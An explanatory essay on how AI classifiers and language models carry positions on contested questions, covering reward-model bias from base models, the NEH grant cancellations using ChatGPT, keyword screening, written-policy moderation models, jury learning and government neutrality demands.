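Only the difference between the two scores counts, so a reward model learns from whatever distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones.

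In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) audited three datasets used for this kind of training. They drew up a list of seven values from the philosophical literature, and five researchers used it to label 6,501 examples from an Anthropic dataset. Information seeking (37.0%) and wisdom or knowledge (30.8%) were the most common values, and justice and rights (3.1%) was the least common. They trained a classifier on these labels and used it to sort all three datasets. People who checked 500 of its decisions agreed with 84% of them. Justice and rights was the least common value in every dataset, and made up 0.04% of OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons.

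Obi and colleagues worry that models trained on such data will handle questions of justice poorly, and they may be right, but the audit gives little evidence about which side of a question the models will learn to take. In the Anthropic data, justice and rights made up 1.76% of both the chosen and the rejected texts, and wisdom made up 33.84% of the chosen texts and 33.71% of the rejected ones. The two texts in a pair normally begin with the same request, and the value labels seem to depend on the subject of the conversation. To find a position, an auditor would have to compare the two replies to a request and record how the preferred one differs. The auditor could then confirm the finding by training two reward models from the same base, one on each group's preferences.

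*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite experiment, the clearest case of attribution so far. The researchers used the same preference data and training settings for two reward models and changed only the starting language model, using Meta's Llama for one and Google's Gemma for the other. Both reward models scored every word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

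The Llama version ranked words about individual achievement ("agency") higher than the Gemma version did, and the Gemma version ranked words about relationships ("communion") higher. Ten published reward models had shown the same split. One built on Llama ranked "Freedom" first, and one built on Gemma ranked "Love" first. The gap narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. It took roughly 100,000 preferences to bring the two versions close together. Reward models built on a third base, Qwen, still showed a gap after that many.

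Christian and colleagues also compared the pretrained Llama and Gemma models, before any training on preferences. These already differed in the same direction in the probabilities they gave to these words, so the preference data can't have created the difference, although it could reduce it. The experiment can't show which part of a base model is responsible, because swapping Llama for Gemma changes the training text, design and vocabulary all at once. One-word answers are also very different from decisions about posts or photographs. Still, a company that trains a moderation system on its own annotators' labels should probably try two base models before it assumes that the result reflects the annotators.

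### What outsiders can infer

Christian and colleagues could run this experiment because anyone can download Llama and Gemma. Outsiders have neither the training data nor the weights for most commercial systems, and few could afford to retrain the model even if they had both. CLIP's weights are public, but *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) notes that its pretraining data isn't. Birhane and colleagues knew of only one public source, OpenCLIP, that offered models with the same architecture trained on different amounts of data. The larger of its two datasets has since been withdrawn over concerns that it contained images of child sexual abuse.

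Comparing a commercial system before and after an update is a poor way to trace a position to its source. The company may have changed the data, the preferences and the hidden instructions together, so a different result wouldn't show which change was responsible.

Outsiders can usually still experiment with the last stage. They can reword the prompt, rename or add options, allow the system to decline, and move the threshold if the system returns scores. If one of these changes makes the position disappear, they have found a cause and probably an easy fix. If the position remains after all of them, training is the more likely source, but outsiders can't tell whether the position came from the web text or from the people who rated the answers.

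Adding a definition that protects women barely reduced Hy4's excess errors on them, so a missing definition probably wasn't the main cause. An outsider could next test whether an open model with a known training history makes the same excess errors, and whether training it on different labels removes them. That would show how such errors can arise, but only Hy4's developer could confirm that this happened in Hy4.

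## What goes wrong when the output is taken as neutral

People who treat a classifier's output as plain fact have no reason to look for a position in it. In March 2025, two US government officials used ChatGPT to find humanities grants related to "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Within a month, the government had cancelled more than 1,400 grants. Some of the affected scholars and organisations sued, and the lawsuit revealed the prompt, the model's answers and the officials' sworn testimony.

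### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds research, museums, archives and documentaries. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) describes how the agency usually awards grants. Outside experts review an application, staff and a council of private citizens make recommendations, and the chair decides. The agency rarely took a grant back, and one senior official could recall only "a couple" of terminations in about twenty years.

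On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants for DEI. The order did not define the term, as the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) points out. NEH staff then rated each grant awarded since January 2021 "high", "medium", "low" or "N/A" for its connection with DEI, environmental justice or "gender ideology".

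On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had set up to cut spending. Neither had experience reviewing humanities projects. Fox took the 1,162 grants that the staff had rated "N/A" and gave ChatGPT the short description of each. The prompt, which appears in the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The model was instructed to respond "factually" in under 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation.

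Fox then made a spreadsheet of 1,057 grants marked as DEI. These were the grants for which ChatGPT had answered yes, plus every grant the staff had rated as a risk. Neither ChatGPT nor the staff had flagged about 400 others. Fox and Cavanaugh treated those as "wasteful" unless they fitted the new administration's priorities, and cancelled nearly all of them too. The final lists had 1,477 grants to cancel. About 40 survived, mostly archival projects such as the Papers of George Washington.

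The agency's acting chair, Michael McDonald, objected to part of this, writing to Fox on 1 April that the projects the staff had rated "N/A" were "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the recommendation to spare projects with no DEI component, and Fox sent the termination notices with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. McDonald testified that he had not known anyone had used ChatGPT.

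### How often ChatGPT answered yes

Rogelberg (2026), in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum’s HVAC*, reports that ChatGPT flagged 1,057 of the 1,162 grants it analysed, which would be 91%. But the 1,057 include the grants that staff had flagged, which were not among the 1,162, so the true percentage is lower.

The other totals allow a better estimate. About 40 grants were kept and 1,477 were cancelled, making roughly 1,517 in all. Subtracting the 1,057 marked as DEI leaves about 460 unmarked. Fox marked every grant that the staff had rated as a risk, so those 460 must be among the 1,162 that ChatGPT judged. ChatGPT therefore answered yes for about 1,162 − 460 = 702, or 60%. The plaintiffs' rounder figure of 400 unmarked grants gives 762, or 66%.

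The model's answers differed from those of the agency's staff on most of these grants. McMahon suspects that the repeated requests signaled that the officials wanted reasons to cancel, and that the model supplied them. That may be partly true, but a model that simply gave the answer the officials wanted would not have answered no at least 400 times.

### Mistakes and positions among the answers

Some of the flagged grants were for work about minorities, including a documentary on the 1873 Colfax Massacre of Black people, an anthology of stories by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union, and a book about deaths at boarding schools for Native American children.

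Others are much harder to explain. The High Point Museum in North Carolina had a $349,000 grant to replace its air conditioning. ChatGPT linked this to DEI because better preservation would help provide "greater access to diverse audiences". In the American Historical Association's *Exhibit 21* (2026), another court document, a museum had funding to clean and rehouse about 1,500 objects after a flood. The stated connection with DEI was that the money would support an intern. ChatGPT also flagged an edition of the laws of ancient Rome and a project to digitize old Boston Pops concerts.

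Under oath, Fox described any grant about a specific minority group (a particular ethnicity, culture, race, gender or religion) as DEI. By that definition, the model was right to label the anthology of Jewish writers as DEI and wrong to label the air conditioning that way. McDonald, who served the same administration, would have counted some answers that fit Fox's definition as errors. Asked about a grant for Holocaust education, McDonald said it had nothing to do with DEI.

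Whether the history of a minority is "DEI" is therefore a contested question in this report's sense, and ChatGPT's answers often matched Fox's side. The plaintiffs add that ChatGPT never flagged a grant because it concerned a white, male or heterosexual group. It came close to doing so when it flagged the restoration of a house in Albany because the work would celebrate the culture of the Dutch colonial period.

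According to Rogelberg, 11 of the grants were for air-conditioning equipment, and ChatGPT flagged only two of them. The descriptions were not identical, so the model may have reacted to a phrase about access in one flagged grant and a phrase about climate change in the other. But DOGE had no policy on museum ventilation, and ChatGPT's answers don't seem to reflect any position on it.

### What the model decided and what people decided

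| Choice | Who made it |
| --- | --- |
| To review only grants awarded under President Biden | Officials |
| To judge a project by its short description, without the application | Fox and Cavanaugh |
| To count any connection, however slight ("at all") | Fox, in the prompt |
| To allow only yes or no | Fox, in the prompt |
| What "DEI" means | ChatGPT, since the prompt left it open |
| Which descriptions fit that meaning | ChatGPT |
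| To cancel a grant after a yes | Fox and Cavanaugh |
| To cancel most grants after a no as well | Fox and Cavanaugh |

The words "at all" work much like a very low threshold. Almost anything a museum does has some effect on who can visit it, so even the answer about air conditioning is defensible if we take the question literally. Fox applied a similarly low threshold to the staff's ratings by counting every "low" as a yes.

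The instruction to answer "factually" could not make up for the missing definition of DEI. A model can report as a fact that a description mentions Jewish writers, but whether that makes a project DEI depends on how DEI is defined. The model also had to answer "Yes." or "No." before giving its explanation, so a reader can't assume that the explanation caused the decision.

ChatGPT's decisions probably changed the outcome for fewer grants than the headlines suggest. The officials cancelled about 97% of the Biden-era grants, including most of those for which ChatGPT's answer was no. But a yes ruled out saving the grant, since Cavanaugh testified that grants related to DEI could not be on the list to keep. It also gave the officials a written reason to show McDonald. Nobody can know whether they would have cancelled as many grants without a spreadsheet of several hundred such reasons.

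### The government's defence and the ruling

The government argued that it was lawfully carrying out the president's orders and cutting spending. It also described ChatGPT as a minor part of the process. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", and the government's lawyers said Fox had used them only to draw out context from the descriptions and inform the rationale. McMahon compared this to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it", and read it as a claim that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing.

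Neither Fox nor the government could name one grant that Fox had spared after disagreeing with ChatGPT's reason. The officials had not read the applications, so they had little to check the reasons against. The defence would have some force if the answers had been a first pass that a person then checked, since many sensible procedures use a classifier to pick out cases for someone to read.

A second defence was that the government need not pay for every kind of speech. McMahon accepts the principle, and the Supreme Court has upheld limits that Congress placed on its own programmes. But Congress had told the NEH to support work reflecting the country's diversity, including the culture of minority and tribal communities, and DOGE had treated that diversity as a reason to cancel funding.

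On 7 May 2026, McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the First Amendment's protection of speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal treatment, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. According to LCW's *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process*, the court permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations and ordered it to withdraw the notices.

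The Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* reported that it was unclear at the time whether the government would appeal. The plaintiffs had appealed in August 2025, but over an earlier order that dismissed some of their claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

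McMahon objected to cancelling grants for their viewpoint and to who cancelled them, and would presumably have ruled the same way if Fox had applied the same test by hand. The ruling is therefore not a general ban on using language models to sort grants. It is more about who is responsible for a classifier's decisions than about which classifiers an agency may use.

### Keyword lists

Other agencies used a cruder method. They have admitted screening research grants at the University of California for keywords related to diversity, gender, vaccine hesitancy and COVID-19, and terminating over a thousand of them (Zinshteyn, 2026, *White House admits it used keywords to kill billions*). On 16 November 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear a case about cancelled grants at the university (CBS News, *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*).

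A keyword list is also a classifier, which in its simplest form returns yes if a text contains any word on the list. Fox had made such a list before trying ChatGPT, with terms including "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "melting pot", "citizenship" and "gay". Fox claimed to have discarded the results, but the plaintiffs found that Fox had emailed the spreadsheet from one work account to another on 3 April.

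The method makes obvious mistakes. A list that includes "native" can flag a study of native grasses, and one that includes "equity" can flag a history of private equity. The method also misses anything the list's author didn't think of. None of the terms McMahon quotes would match "Jewish writers" or "air conditioning", so ChatGPT extended the search well beyond them.

Anyone can read a keyword list and see what it selects for. The plaintiffs could point out that Fox's list had no "white", "Caucasian" or "heterosexual", and could ask Fox about it under oath. When they asked how ChatGPT had understood "DEI", Fox answered "I don't know." They had the model's answers and explanations, but no rule they could check against the next grant. So a keyword list may be easier to challenge even if it classifies worse. Being readable doesn't make the list neutral, since its author chose every word.

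### Hidden choices and missing responsibility

The NEH case shows how an undefined term can hide a choice. Fox had a working definition of DEI, but it became public only at a deposition ten months later. If the prompt had included the definition, McDonald could have objected before the notices went out. A model may not follow a definition it is given, as the small effect of HateCheck's definition on Hy4 showed, but writing the definition down lets other people see it and dispute it.

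It was also hard to tell who was responsible. The notices carried the name of McDonald, who had not chosen the grants. Fox had chosen them, but relied on a tool and couldn't describe how it interpreted the key term. Grantees received a form letter that gave no individual reason. Even the court first got an incomplete account. The government initially handed over 27 documents, none of which mentioned keywords or AI, and produced about 3,700 more only after McMahon ordered a fuller search. A grantee who had just asked the agency what happened would have had little chance of finding out.

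### The same boundary everywhere

A disputed decision does more damage when every organisation a person can turn to makes the same one. Suppose three funders each wrongly reject 20% of good projects. If they judge independently, all three will reject about 8 in every 1,000 good projects (0.2³ = 0.008), and those projects get no money. If all three use the same classifier, 200 in every 1,000 get no money, although each funder's error rate is still 20%.

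Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that when several firms adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own judgement. Their proof concerns choices such as hiring, where some candidates really are better than others, so it doesn't directly cover contested questions, which have no agreed ranking. But a shared classifier can still exclude the same projects everywhere. If a project is acceptable under one reasonable definition but not under another, and all the funders use a classifier based on the second, they will all reject it.

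Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that a single arbitrary decision doesn't necessarily wrong the person it affects, but that arbitrariness becomes a serious moral concern when the same rule shuts someone out of a wide range of opportunities.

*Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado et al., 2024) found that moderation models which perform equally well on average can give the same post conflicting labels, and that the cause can be as trivial as the random seed used in training. A platform that deploys one of these models applies its arbitrary decisions to all users.

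Commercial moderation systems currently differ too much to form a monoculture across platforms, but a single decision boundary can already determine the outcome of a great many cases within one very large platform or across one government's agencies.

### Research findings that depend on the model

Social scientists also use language models to label texts, then run statistics on the labels. If the category is contested, the choice of model can determine the finding.

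Suppose a researcher wants to know whether funding for diversity projects has grown, and compares 100 grants from each of two years (the numbers are invented). The first year has 20 histories of minority groups and 15 programmes to attract new audiences. The second has 30 histories and 10 programmes. Two models can each apply their own definition of a diversity project correctly and still give opposite results. The total rises from 35 to 40 if the definition includes both kinds of project, but falls from 15 to 10 if it includes only the programmes.

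In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often results change in practice. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models, and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the resulting labels. About one hypothesis in three led to a wrong conclusion with the best models, and about half did with small models. A dishonest researcher could make almost any result look statistically significant by trying a few models and a handful of prompt wordings.

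A conclusion is "wrong" here if it differs from the one based on human labels. That standard is sensible for many tasks, but on contested categories some "wrong" conclusions may be right by another group's definition, as when experts and crowdworkers disagree about which chatbot replies are unsafe. Readers of such a study need to know whose definition the labels follow, whether a person or a model produced them.

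### Pictures scored as "racy"

A score that looks technical can affect what people see. For the *Guardian* in 2023, the journalists Mauro and Schellmann tested image classifiers that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold to detect sexual content. Some of these tools scored how "racy" a picture was.

In one test, Microsoft's tool gave a photograph of Mauro shirtless in long trousers a raciness score below 22%. When Mauro put on a bra, which covers more skin, the score rose to 97%. The tools also gave high scores to medical pictures, including a US National Cancer Institute picture of a breast examination.

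The journalists then posted two pictures on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. One showed two women in underwear, which Microsoft's tool scored 96%, and the other showed two shirtless men, which it scored 14%. After an hour, the women's picture had 8 views and the men's had 655. This is only one pair of posts, and the journalists could not see how LinkedIn had ranked them, so it is weak evidence about how much reach such pictures lose. The bra test is stronger, because the same person posed for both pictures. The companies have had years to change these tools, so the scores may not reflect how they work now.

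People disagree about how much skin is suggestive, and even a tool that scored men and women alike would reflect a position on that. Scoring a woman's body as more sexual than a man's in similar dress is better described as a social bias. Photographers and health educators who lost viewers would not have known about either the position or the bias, because a platform can show a picture to fewer people without telling the person who posted it.

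### Are human reviewers any better?

Defenders of automated sorting can reply that human reviewers have values too, and apply them less consistently. The NEH's own staff, for example, rated a book on Black women's experiences "medium" for DEI because it discussed white supremacy and discrimination. Yet they had rated both a book on activists who opposed white supremacists and the book on deaths at Native American boarding schools "N/A". Different employees may have rated them, or the same employee on different days. ChatGPT flagged both "N/A" books, which is arguably more consistent with the staff's "medium" rating of the first book.

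Expert review isn't very consistent either. In *Low Agreement among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health. Reviewers who rated the same application agreed no more than reviewers who rated different ones. All the applications had eventually won funding, though, so they probably differed little in quality.

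The objection is therefore right that replacing a classifier with people doesn't remove value judgements, and it may make the outcome depend more on luck. The choice of people also matters, since the judgements of Fox and Cavanaugh, the human reviewers, were not obviously better than ChatGPT's. The advantage of the NEH's normal process over both was that several people with different views read the full application, and each could object before the chair decided.

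Consistency is valuable when people agree on the right answer, or when someone with authority over the question has published a rule. For example, two clerks should read the same deadline the same way. A consistent mistake is also easier to find and correct than a scattered one, because a tester can reproduce it by submitting the same input again.

On a contested question without such a rule, a consistent classifier applies the same disputed answer to everybody. Inconsistent reviewers at least leave a rejected applicant some chance elsewhere, but this is a poor kind of fairness because it depends on luck. An applicant might reasonably prefer a rule they dislike to a lottery, provided they can read the rule and challenge it. The NEH's grantees could not read or challenge a rule before their money stopped.

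## Deciding what to do with a measured position

Suppose the photo archive accepts that its classifier favours buildings over tents and vans when it applies the tag "home". The archive can keep this position and tell people about it. It can also write down its own answer to what counts as a home and have a model apply it, choose whose judgement the model should follow, or have a person decide about tents and vans. Some customers and governments ask instead for a neutral classifier, but neutrality is harder to turn into an instruction.

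### Keeping the position and disclosing it

Keeping the position is reasonable if the archive agrees with it, or if changing it would cause more problems than the gap does. Users then need a specific note, such as "In our test, the model gave this tag to 82 of 100 houses and flats, but only 47 of 100 tents and vans that people lived in." A picture editor who reads this will know to search for "tent" as well.

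*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Political Nutrition Label" for language models, modelled on food labels. It would report a model's leanings separately for economic and social questions, along with the training data and the make-up of the teams that built and evaluated the model. Each country and language would need its own label. The paper leaves open whether companies, governments or users should decide what goes on the label.

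Disclosing a classifier's position doesn't change its decisions. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which biased models influenced people's political choices even when those people knew about the bias. In moderation, disclosure also helps the wrong person, because it lets the operator choose another system but gives no such choice to someone whose joke was removed.

The archive could test its note by giving it to twenty people and asking them to predict the classifier's labels for fifty new photographs. If they do no better than twenty people who haven't seen the note, the note is too vague. The archive also has to update the figures in the note whenever the model changes.

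### Writing the criterion down

An ordinary classifier learns its criterion from labelled examples, so nobody has to state it. *Enabling Classifiers to Make Judgements Explicitly Aligned with Human Values* (Bang, Yu and colleagues, 2022) proposed making the criterion a separate input. The classifier receives a text and a value written as a sentence, and decides whether the text is sexist according to that value. A remark that nursing is women's work is sexist under the value "Men and women are equally capable for any role", but not under the opposite value, that biology makes some roles more appropriate for women. If the value is unrelated to the text, the classifier should answer "not applicable". Engineers can then build a model that applies whatever value it is given, and other people can debate which value to use.

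Bang and colleagues wrote 38 values, an opposing pair for each of 19 kinds of sexism. They used a large language model, OPT-175B, to generate example texts for each value, then trained smaller models on those texts. The best smaller model classified texts correctly 74% of the time, compared with 55% for OPT-175B itself. When the researchers tested only on values they had left out of training, accuracy fell to about 58%.

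The best model's score of 74% is weak evidence that a model can judge a borderline remark under an unfamiliar value. Each test text appeared with the value that makes it sexist, with the opposite value, and with an unrelated one. A program could ignore the text and score 67% by answering "sexist" for the 19 values and "not sexist" for their 19 opposites. To beat that, the best model must have recognised that some values were unrelated to the text.

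Operators can now put a whole policy into a language model's prompt. In October 2025, OpenAI released two open models built for this purpose. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), they take a policy and a text, and return a decision and the reasoning behind it. A gaming forum could enforce a rule about posts on cheating without first collecting thousands of labelled posts, and change the rule later without retraining the model.

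OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which models judged each text under several policies and got credit for it only if they were right under every one. The larger model scored 46.3%, compared with 43.2% for OpenAI's general model gpt-5-thinking and 32.5% for the model OpenAI adapted it from. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies were used per text, but if there were five and errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy.

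OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still perform better, and that the new models are hard to run on everything a platform receives. For its own similar tool, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the texts that need a closer look. If the small classifier misses a text, the larger model never checks it against the written policy, so the small classifier's boundary still matters. OpenAI also warns that the models' reasoning can include language that doesn't reflect the policy, so an operator can't treat that reasoning as proof that the model applied it.

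### What a definition changes

In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) measured how much a written definition improves hate-speech classification. Their evaluation, HATEDECIDE, uses four English datasets that define hate speech differently. One definition excludes attacks on people solely for being male, white or heterosexual, while another covers hostility over any innate characteristic. They focused on structured decision models, which take a question and a fixed list of answers, and return one answer along with a score for every answer on the list. Six such set-ups and CoPE, a moderation model trained to apply written policies, classified the same texts with and without the dataset's definition.

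Across 28 comparisons, the definition significantly improved agreement with the dataset's labels 8 times, significantly reduced it 8 times, and made no clear difference 12 times. CoPE's agreement fell on three of the four datasets. The definitions still changed up to 28% of a model's decisions. In one case, 21% of the decisions changed, and twice as many of those became wrong as became right.

Paschalides and colleagues also split each definition into separate questions, such as whether a text targets a group and whether it is abusive. On three of the datasets, this improved 6 of 30 results and worsened 11. When a text counts as hateful only if every answer is yes, a single mistaken "no" lets a hateful text through. A model called Decider found 76% of the hateful texts in HateCheck with a single question but only 17% with separate ones. The separate answers do let a reviewer see which criterion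 decided a case.

A decision counts as "wrong" here if it differs from the dataset's label. If the annotators did not follow their own definition closely, a model that followed it would score worse. Paschalides and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Because of it, their results can't show how faithfully a model applies a definition.

*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested this more directly by giving models different criteria for the same text and checking whether the answer changed when it should. The criteria were offensive wording, harmful intent, and usable detail on how to do harm. The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" shows harmful intent but contains no instructions, yet Llama 3.1 70B labelled it unsafe under both the intent and the detail criteria.

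Ordinary accuracy can hide this kind of failure. Suppose two criteria give the same label to 80 posts out of 100 and opposite labels to the other 20. A model that ignores the criterion but makes no other mistakes labels the 80 posts correctly under both criteria, but each of the other 20 correctly under only one. Its average accuracy is 90%, even though it never labels any of those 20 correctly under both.

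The four models that Zhang and colleagues tested agreed with the ordinary labels 90% to 94% of the time on a set of real chatbot conversations. Where intent and instructions called for different labels, the models gave the correct pair of answers only 6% to 17% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each answer. On the other three datasets, the figures were between 22% and 53%.

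In this study, another model, GPT-4.1, scored each text on six features, and fixed rules turned the scores into the correct labels. Five people also labelled 200 of the texts. Their majority label matched the derived one 82% of the time for wording, 84% for intent and 98% for instructions, so bad labels are unlikely to explain results as low as 6%. The models tested included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer ones may do better.

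### When a policy conflicts with the default

These results suggest that models often fall back on a default idea of what is harmful when a policy calls for something narrower. HateCheck's definition had a small effect on Hy4's errors about women, which fits this explanation. But neither 2026 study isolates policies that contradict the model's default on a contested question, which matter most here. OpenAI's published scores don't separate such policies from the rest either.

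An operator can test whether a model follows a written policy by giving it two opposite ones. Suppose the archive's model tags 47 of 100 tents and vans as "home" when it has no policy. Under "a home is any place where someone lives", it should tag nearly all of them, and under "only buildings count", almost none. If the counts are 95 and 4, the model can follow either policy. If they are 62 and 40, switching policies changed the total by only 22 out of a possible 100, and the archive's users will still see mostly the model's default. The model should also tag ordinary houses equally often under both policies. Otherwise, one policy may just be making it answer "yes" more often in general.

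A model is sometimes right to resist a policy. Zhang and colleagues point out that a site for adults can reasonably permit legal sexual content, so a moderation model shouldn't refuse every policy about sex. But they want models to reject criteria that promote harm. A model that applied any rule it was given would be just as useful to an operator who wanted abuse to stay up.

### Choosing whose judgement to follow

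Some operators can't put a criterion into words, or know that their users would never agree on one. They can still decide whose labels should count. In *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), the operator does this by describing a jury. The method needs a dataset that records who gave each label. Gordon and colleagues used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people, from a pool of 17,280 annotators who had answered questions about themselves. It works as follows:

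1. The operator fills twelve seats by description, for example four people who consider religion important and eight who don't.
2. For a new comment, a neural network predicts the rating that each annotator in the dataset would give. It uses the text, what it has learned about that annotator and the groups they belong to, much as a film service predicts what a subscriber will like.
3. The program randomly draws twelve annotators who fit the seats and averages their predicted ratings.
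4. It repeats the draw many times and takes the median jury's average as the verdict. It also reports how often the juries disagreed with one another.

Suppose the comment is a joke about a religion, and the network predicts a rating of 2.0 from each religious juror and 0.4 from each of the others (the numbers are invented). The average is

(4 × 2.0 + 8 × 0.4) / 12 ≈ 0.93

If comments with an average rating above 1 count as toxic, the joke stays up. With five religious jurors and seven others, the average would be 1.07 and the joke would come down. Gordon and colleagues call this second panel a counterfactual jury, meaning the one that reverses the verdict with the fewest changes in membership, and their program can find it automatically. If changing one seat is enough, the operator knows that the case is close.

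In a trial, 18 moderators from Discord, Reddit and similar communities designed juries, 16 of which the researchers could analyse. The share of non-white people on the juries was 2.9 times that among the dataset's annotators, and the juries changed 14% of the classifier's decisions. The network's predictions for individual annotators were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given annotators' groups but not their identities had an average error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning about individuals.

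With jury learning, the operator chooses explicitly whose views count, which a majority vote leaves implicit, and can change that choice without paying for new labels. But the jurors never see the comment. A network predicts their votes, and it may wrongly count someone as voting to remove a joke they would have found funny. This risk is probably greatest for small groups, such as the 54 Hispanic conservative men in the test data. An operator who already knows which verdict they want can also change the jury's makeup until they get it. The 14% change in decisions shows that a jury's membership matters, but not that the new decisions are better.

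To test a jury, the operator should recruit people who fit each kind of seat, have them rate new comments, and compare their ratings with the predictions for that kind of seat. Publishing the list of seats before the system processes any comments would make it harder to choose a jury for its verdicts.

Telling a language model to judge as a particular kind of person is cheaper, but a poor substitute. Civelli and colleagues had models answer the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 invented personas. For each model, they selected the 200 personas furthest to the economic left and the 200 furthest to the right, then had the model judge 688 posts attacking political groups as each of those personas. With Llama-3.1-70B, the personas disagreed about 663 of the posts. On those posts, average agreement (kappa) was 0.56 between personas on the same side and 0.39 between personas on opposite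 sides. For general hate speech, where the personas came from the four corners of the political map, the difference was much smaller (0.88 and 0.84 over all posts).

A short description can move a model towards one side on political posts, but even personas on the same side often disagreed. The larger model tended to protect the persona's own side. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B did not, and its left-wing personas flagged more posts whichever side the posts attacked. Some personas are hardly political. The test put one in the left-libertarian corner even though its description mentions only a sports fan's indifference to college basketball. An operator who wants a community's judgement should ask its members instead of relying on a persona.

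### Passing the case to people

A classifier doesn't have to decide every case. The cost argument for choosing a threshold also shows when to ask a person. As before, p is the probability of hate speech, and C_FP and C_FN are the costs of a wrong removal and a missed hateful post. Let C_R be the cost of a review. If reviewers always decided correctly, a review would be worthwhile whenever it cost less than both automatic decisions:

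C_R < p × C_FN and C_R < (1 − p) × C_FP

This gives a range of scores:

C_R / C_FN < p < 1 − C_R / C_FP

With weights of 4 for a missed hateful post, 1 for a wrong removal and 0.4 for a review, the service should send posts that score between 0.1 and 0.6 to human reviewers.

A contested question has no correct answer for a human reviewer to find, but the reviewer can still look up the context and give a reason that the poster can dispute. The classifier's score is a poor guide to which posts need review. A joke that the training annotators would all have flagged can score close to 1 and never reach a reviewer, even if many other people would defend it. It is probably better to run two reasonable policies, or two differently composed juries, and send reviewers the posts on which they disagree.

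A classifier can also refer texts to another model. In an exploratory analysis by Paschalides and colleagues, sending GPT-6 Sol the texts that a small model classified with the least confidence improved the results on all three datasets tested. This saves money, but it only replaces one model's position with another's. Paschalides and colleagues also warn that the answers to separate questions should not be treated as verified reasons for sanctions, or replace human review and appeal.

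Human review is expensive. A platform that handles a million posts a day and refers 2% of them to human reviewers needs 100 reviewers who each handle 200 posts a day. Reviewers with that workload may just approve the classifier's label. The platform can check for this by hiding the label from a randomly chosen half of the reviewers. If those who see the label agree with it much more often than those who don't, the classifier is still making many of the decisions.

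The platform should also compare referral rates by topic. Fisher and colleagues note that a chatbot that refuses political requests from only one side is biased overall, even if each refusal looks cautious. Likewise, if posts attacking one party wait for review while posts attacking the other come down immediately, the delay favours one side.

### Demands for neutrality

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directed federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be nonpartisan. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors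 can meet this requirement by disclosing information such as a model's standing instructions or test results. A vendor that loses a contract for breaking the principles may have to pay for taking the model out of service.

In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on applying the order. It told agencies to write the principles into their contracts and to obtain documents such as acceptable-use policies and model cards (descriptions of a model and its limits). Users must also have a way to report outputs that break the principles.

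The January 2025 order behind the grant cancellations did not define "DEI", but the July order lists what the term covers in AI. The list includes distorting facts about race or sex, but also concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. People disagree about whether these concepts are ideology or accurate descriptions of society, so the order's definition of neutrality favours one side. Its defenders can reply that it corrects an existing lean, and political questionnaires do tend to place larger models on the libertarian left. The order's ban on built-in judgements covers only those that developers add intentionally. Many classifiers have boundaries that nobody chose, so a model could have a strong position on what counts as hate speech without breaking that rule.

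Fisher and colleagues argue that no model can be fully neutral. A view halfway between left and right is still a political view, and doing nothing tends to favour the stronger side. Neutrality itself depends on values such as tolerance, and it would be impossible to verify because nobody can fully know a developer's intentions or predict the effects of an answer. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites the philosopher John Rawls's related point that neutrality of effect is impossible because institutions inevitably influence the society around them.

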